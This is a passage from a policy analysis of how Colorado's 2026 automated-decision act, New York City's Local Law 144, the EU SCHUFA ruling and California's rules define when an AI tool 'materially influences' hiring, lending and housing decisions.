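The act lets the attorney general write rules on what counts as material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards for comment. Both presume material influence if the tool produced an output such as a score or recommendation about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output (or the tool screened the data they saw), and the decision was consistent with the output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that hiring from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

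This presumption essentially applies the agreement rate to one case at a time. Bail is outside the act, but the Dane County figures show how often such a presumption could be wrong. It would cover all 716 cases in which the judge saw the printout and matched its recommendation. If the printout never caused the judge to depart from its recommendation, it changed only about 7% of those decisions (5.6 percentage points out of 75.5).

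In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

Crenshaw is right about the inference, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The organisation controls its logs and can ask staff to record a view before they see the output, while a rejected applicant can do neither. Wrongly presuming influence also does fairly little harm when the result is a notice and a chance of review. The presumption would be harder to justify if a court used it to award damages.

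The kind of evidence that rebuts the presumption matters more. Under Standard 1, an organisation could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before the output was available, or never viewed the output. It could also show that a documented rule, such as a minimum grade average, settled the case anyway. Each of these is evidence about what would have happened without the tool.

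Standard 2 relies on different evidence, namely that the decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information, reached an outcome consistent with it, and had the authority and understanding to decide. All of this could be true even when the AI determined the outcome. Suppose an experienced loan officer studies an applicant's bank statements, finds the case borderline, and refuses the loan because the AI's score is low. The statements are consistent with the refusal, but would have been equally consistent with an approval. The Wisconsin court's reasoning in *Loomis* had the same weakness.

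The standards also define a minimal factor differently. Under Standard 1, such a factor has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. Under Standard 2, a minimal factor is any factor that is not a "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just removed. An output may also count as minimal if other factors played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 would therefore make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the act.

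According to Crenshaw, the department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft dated October 6. The draft keeps the presumption but also accepts consistently applied cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence" as grounds for rebutting it, so a judgement recorded in advance would presumably still help. However, an organisation could avoid the act on paper by having staff add a paragraph about other evidence to every file, whether or not they followed the score.

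### The rules and the lawsuit

The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained that they had little time to prepare, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups urged stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for adopting the rules the act requires, the same day the act takes effect.

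In xAI's lawsuit, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. If it is still suspended in January, organisations will have duties under the act that the attorney general can't yet enforce.

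### Tools that only summarise, organise or route

The 2026 act excludes tools that people use only to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" that someone will then review as part of administrative work. The exclusion applies regardless of the tool's effect, so an AI summary can change a decision, as happened in the experiments with shoppers, and still fall outside the act.

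In the invented housing case, the family lost priority because the summary did not mention that the building had no lift. The summary contained no score or recommendation, so a council could plausibly treat the software as exempt.

A second, narrower exclusion removes summarising and organising from the definition of a consequential decision, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, "other inference" or similar output that materially influences the result. The Department of Law's proposals define an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summary that called the family "selective about housing" might therefore bring the software within the act, because the software would no longer be *solely* summarising. A summary that left out the lift probably would not, although the omission could harm the family just as much.

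Routing and drafting raise similar problems. A tool that assigns applications to a fast or slow queue may determine who gets a place before the places run out. A drafted rejection letter contains no formal recommendation, but a tired caseworker may treat it as one. Organisations could argue that both are exempt, but the act excludes administrative routing as a routine process only if it doesn't materially influence access or eligibility. An official could therefore argue that the act covers a queue that causes people to miss out on places.

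Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable, because offices use software to search, sort and shorten documents all day, and a notice about every such tool would tell people very little. But the exclusion depends on the form of the output, so a summarising tool might remain outside the act even if a randomised comparison with the full file, the best evidence of influence, showed that its summaries changed decisions.

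### A reviewer who does not default to the output

A person who challenges an adverse decision under the act can get "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
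- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors.

This right applies after the decision. Having a qualified person make the original decision doesn't by itself remove the tool from the act's scope.

A low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers default to the AI's output. An organisation could learn more by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

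The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision. It would not allow automated decision-making technology to assist with the review. The organisation would have to record the reviewer's training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. Those records would show if a reviewer approved 50 files in ten minutes. But they would not show how much the original output influenced a careful reviewer to reach the same answer, because the draft does not require the reviewer to record a view before seeing that output.

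The August draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is weak evidence, since a reviewer who reversed decisions at random would produce plenty of them. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was too low. The reviewer doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. It is hard to see how this differs from defaulting to the output, except that someone has checked that the software did what its designers intended. (Crenshaw, by contrast, thinks the interim version of the review rule is still too prescriptive.)

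### Relative weight in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that threshold in three cases: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

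The second test has an advantage, since an auditor can often read the weights straight from the scoring formula. But weight is not influence. Suppose an employer combines three marks out of 100:

| Candidate | Interview (35%) | Experience (35%) | AI score (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 70 | 90 | 76.0 |
| Ben | 75 | 75 | 50 | 67.5 |

Ben did better on both of the other criteria and would have won without the AI. Ana gets the job because the AI scores differ by 40 points and the other marks by only 5. If this pattern is typical, the AI will decide most of the employer's close contests, although it has the smallest weight. The employer could also argue that the score did not overrule anyone, because nobody had decided before adding up the marks. The same example is a problem for Colorado's proposed disclosures. One of them would describe an AI score as "equally weighted"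 with interviewers' scores, which applicants would reasonably take to mean equal influence.

Many employers have no formula for weighing an AI score, so its "weight" is whatever the recruiter remembers giving it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of 391 employers that found only 18 published bias audits. Each of the other employers may have broken the law, not used AI scoring tools, or concluded that its tools fell below the threshold, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

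### A score on which a lender "draws strongly"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered how this right applies to a credit score that one company produces and another uses.

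A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored them. The agency would not disclose how it had weighted the information, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, since the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

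The ruling therefore places duties on the maker of an upstream AI step based on how someone else uses the output. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another, and the agency may not know how either bank uses it.

The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. This shows a strong association but not necessarily a strong effect. Suppose lenders refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants but would have refused 80% of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score may then have made the difference in only about one in six refusals. That would not make the ruling wrong, because the right concerns how a company makes a decision as well as whether the decision would have been different.

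On paper, a lender can weaken the case that it "draws strongly" on a score by requiring an employee to sign each refusal and note a second reason. If the employee still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, records of those decisions would be better evidence than the policy. But a lender that refused only half of its low-scoring applicants might stay below the threshold even if the score caused every one of those refusals.

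### California's human involvement test

California's regulations cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means making a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

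A business that meets all three requirements is outside these rules, however much the tool influences its decisions. The trained physicians in the Pakistan trial had the full written cases and could reject any recommendation, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. If employees reviewed loan applications under similar conditions, their employer could argue that the tool did not replace their judgement at all. The rules could cover a business whose clerk approves every output without reading it, even if a careful reviewer would have reached the same decisions.

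Training records, software permissions and logs of which documents the reviewer opened are useful evidence for this test, although a log can't show whether the reviewer analysed anything. The test is harder to satisfy for people near the bottom of a ranked list. If a recruiter reads 20 of 87 applications and rejects the other 67 unseen, the business would struggle to claim human involvement in those 67 rejections.

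The technology trade group CCIA (2026) considers Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and wants Colorado to tighten it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data-processing limits, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

### The case for simple design thresholds

A threshold based on what a tool is built to do would avoid most of these arguments. If a law covered any software that scores or ranks job applicants, an employer could tell whether it was covered by looking at the product, before anyone applied.

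Timing is a strong reason to prefer this approach for some duties. Colorado's act requires notice before an organisation uses a tool to materially influence a decision. Nobody can know at that point whether the output will affect the outcome, so the organisation has to judge from the tool's design and its own plans for using it. Even after a rejection, a good trial can't usually identify which applicants the tool affected, so the safe course is to notify everyone.

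Most organisations also could not measure the effect. An employer would need about 2,000 decisions, with the AI output withheld in half of them, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on agreement as large as Dane County's. A company that fills 30 posts a year may never collect enough data, and its software would probably change in the meantime.

Design thresholds also have drawbacks. They would cover scores that everyone ignores, and too many notices about tools that make no difference could teach people to ignore the notices that matter. These thresholds also give vendors an incentive to relabel their products. A vendor could replace a score of 32 out of 100 with the sentence "limited evidence of relevant experience" and call it a summary. Colorado's proposed definition of "other inference" would cover that sentence, but not a summary that left out the applicant's best job.

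A badly chosen design threshold can even exclude the tools with the most influence. Crenshaw wants Colorado to exempt software that applies fixed criteria set by people, arguing that it exercises no discretion of its own. But a fixed cut-off can still influence hiring by rejecting thousands of applicants whom a recruiter would have interviewed, even if it is fair and the people who chose it deserve the credit or blame.

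A statute need not use the same test of influence for every duty. Colorado's act already requires developers to supply documentation if they marketed, configured or licensed the tool to materially influence decisions, a test that depends largely on the tool's design. Notices and record-keeping could use a similar test, because they are fairly cheap and have to begin before anyone has data on the tool's effect. Evidence of effect is more important for liability, because a mistake could make a developer liable for a decision its tool did not change. That evidence would be easier to get if organisations had to keep the tool's output and any human judgement recorded before it.
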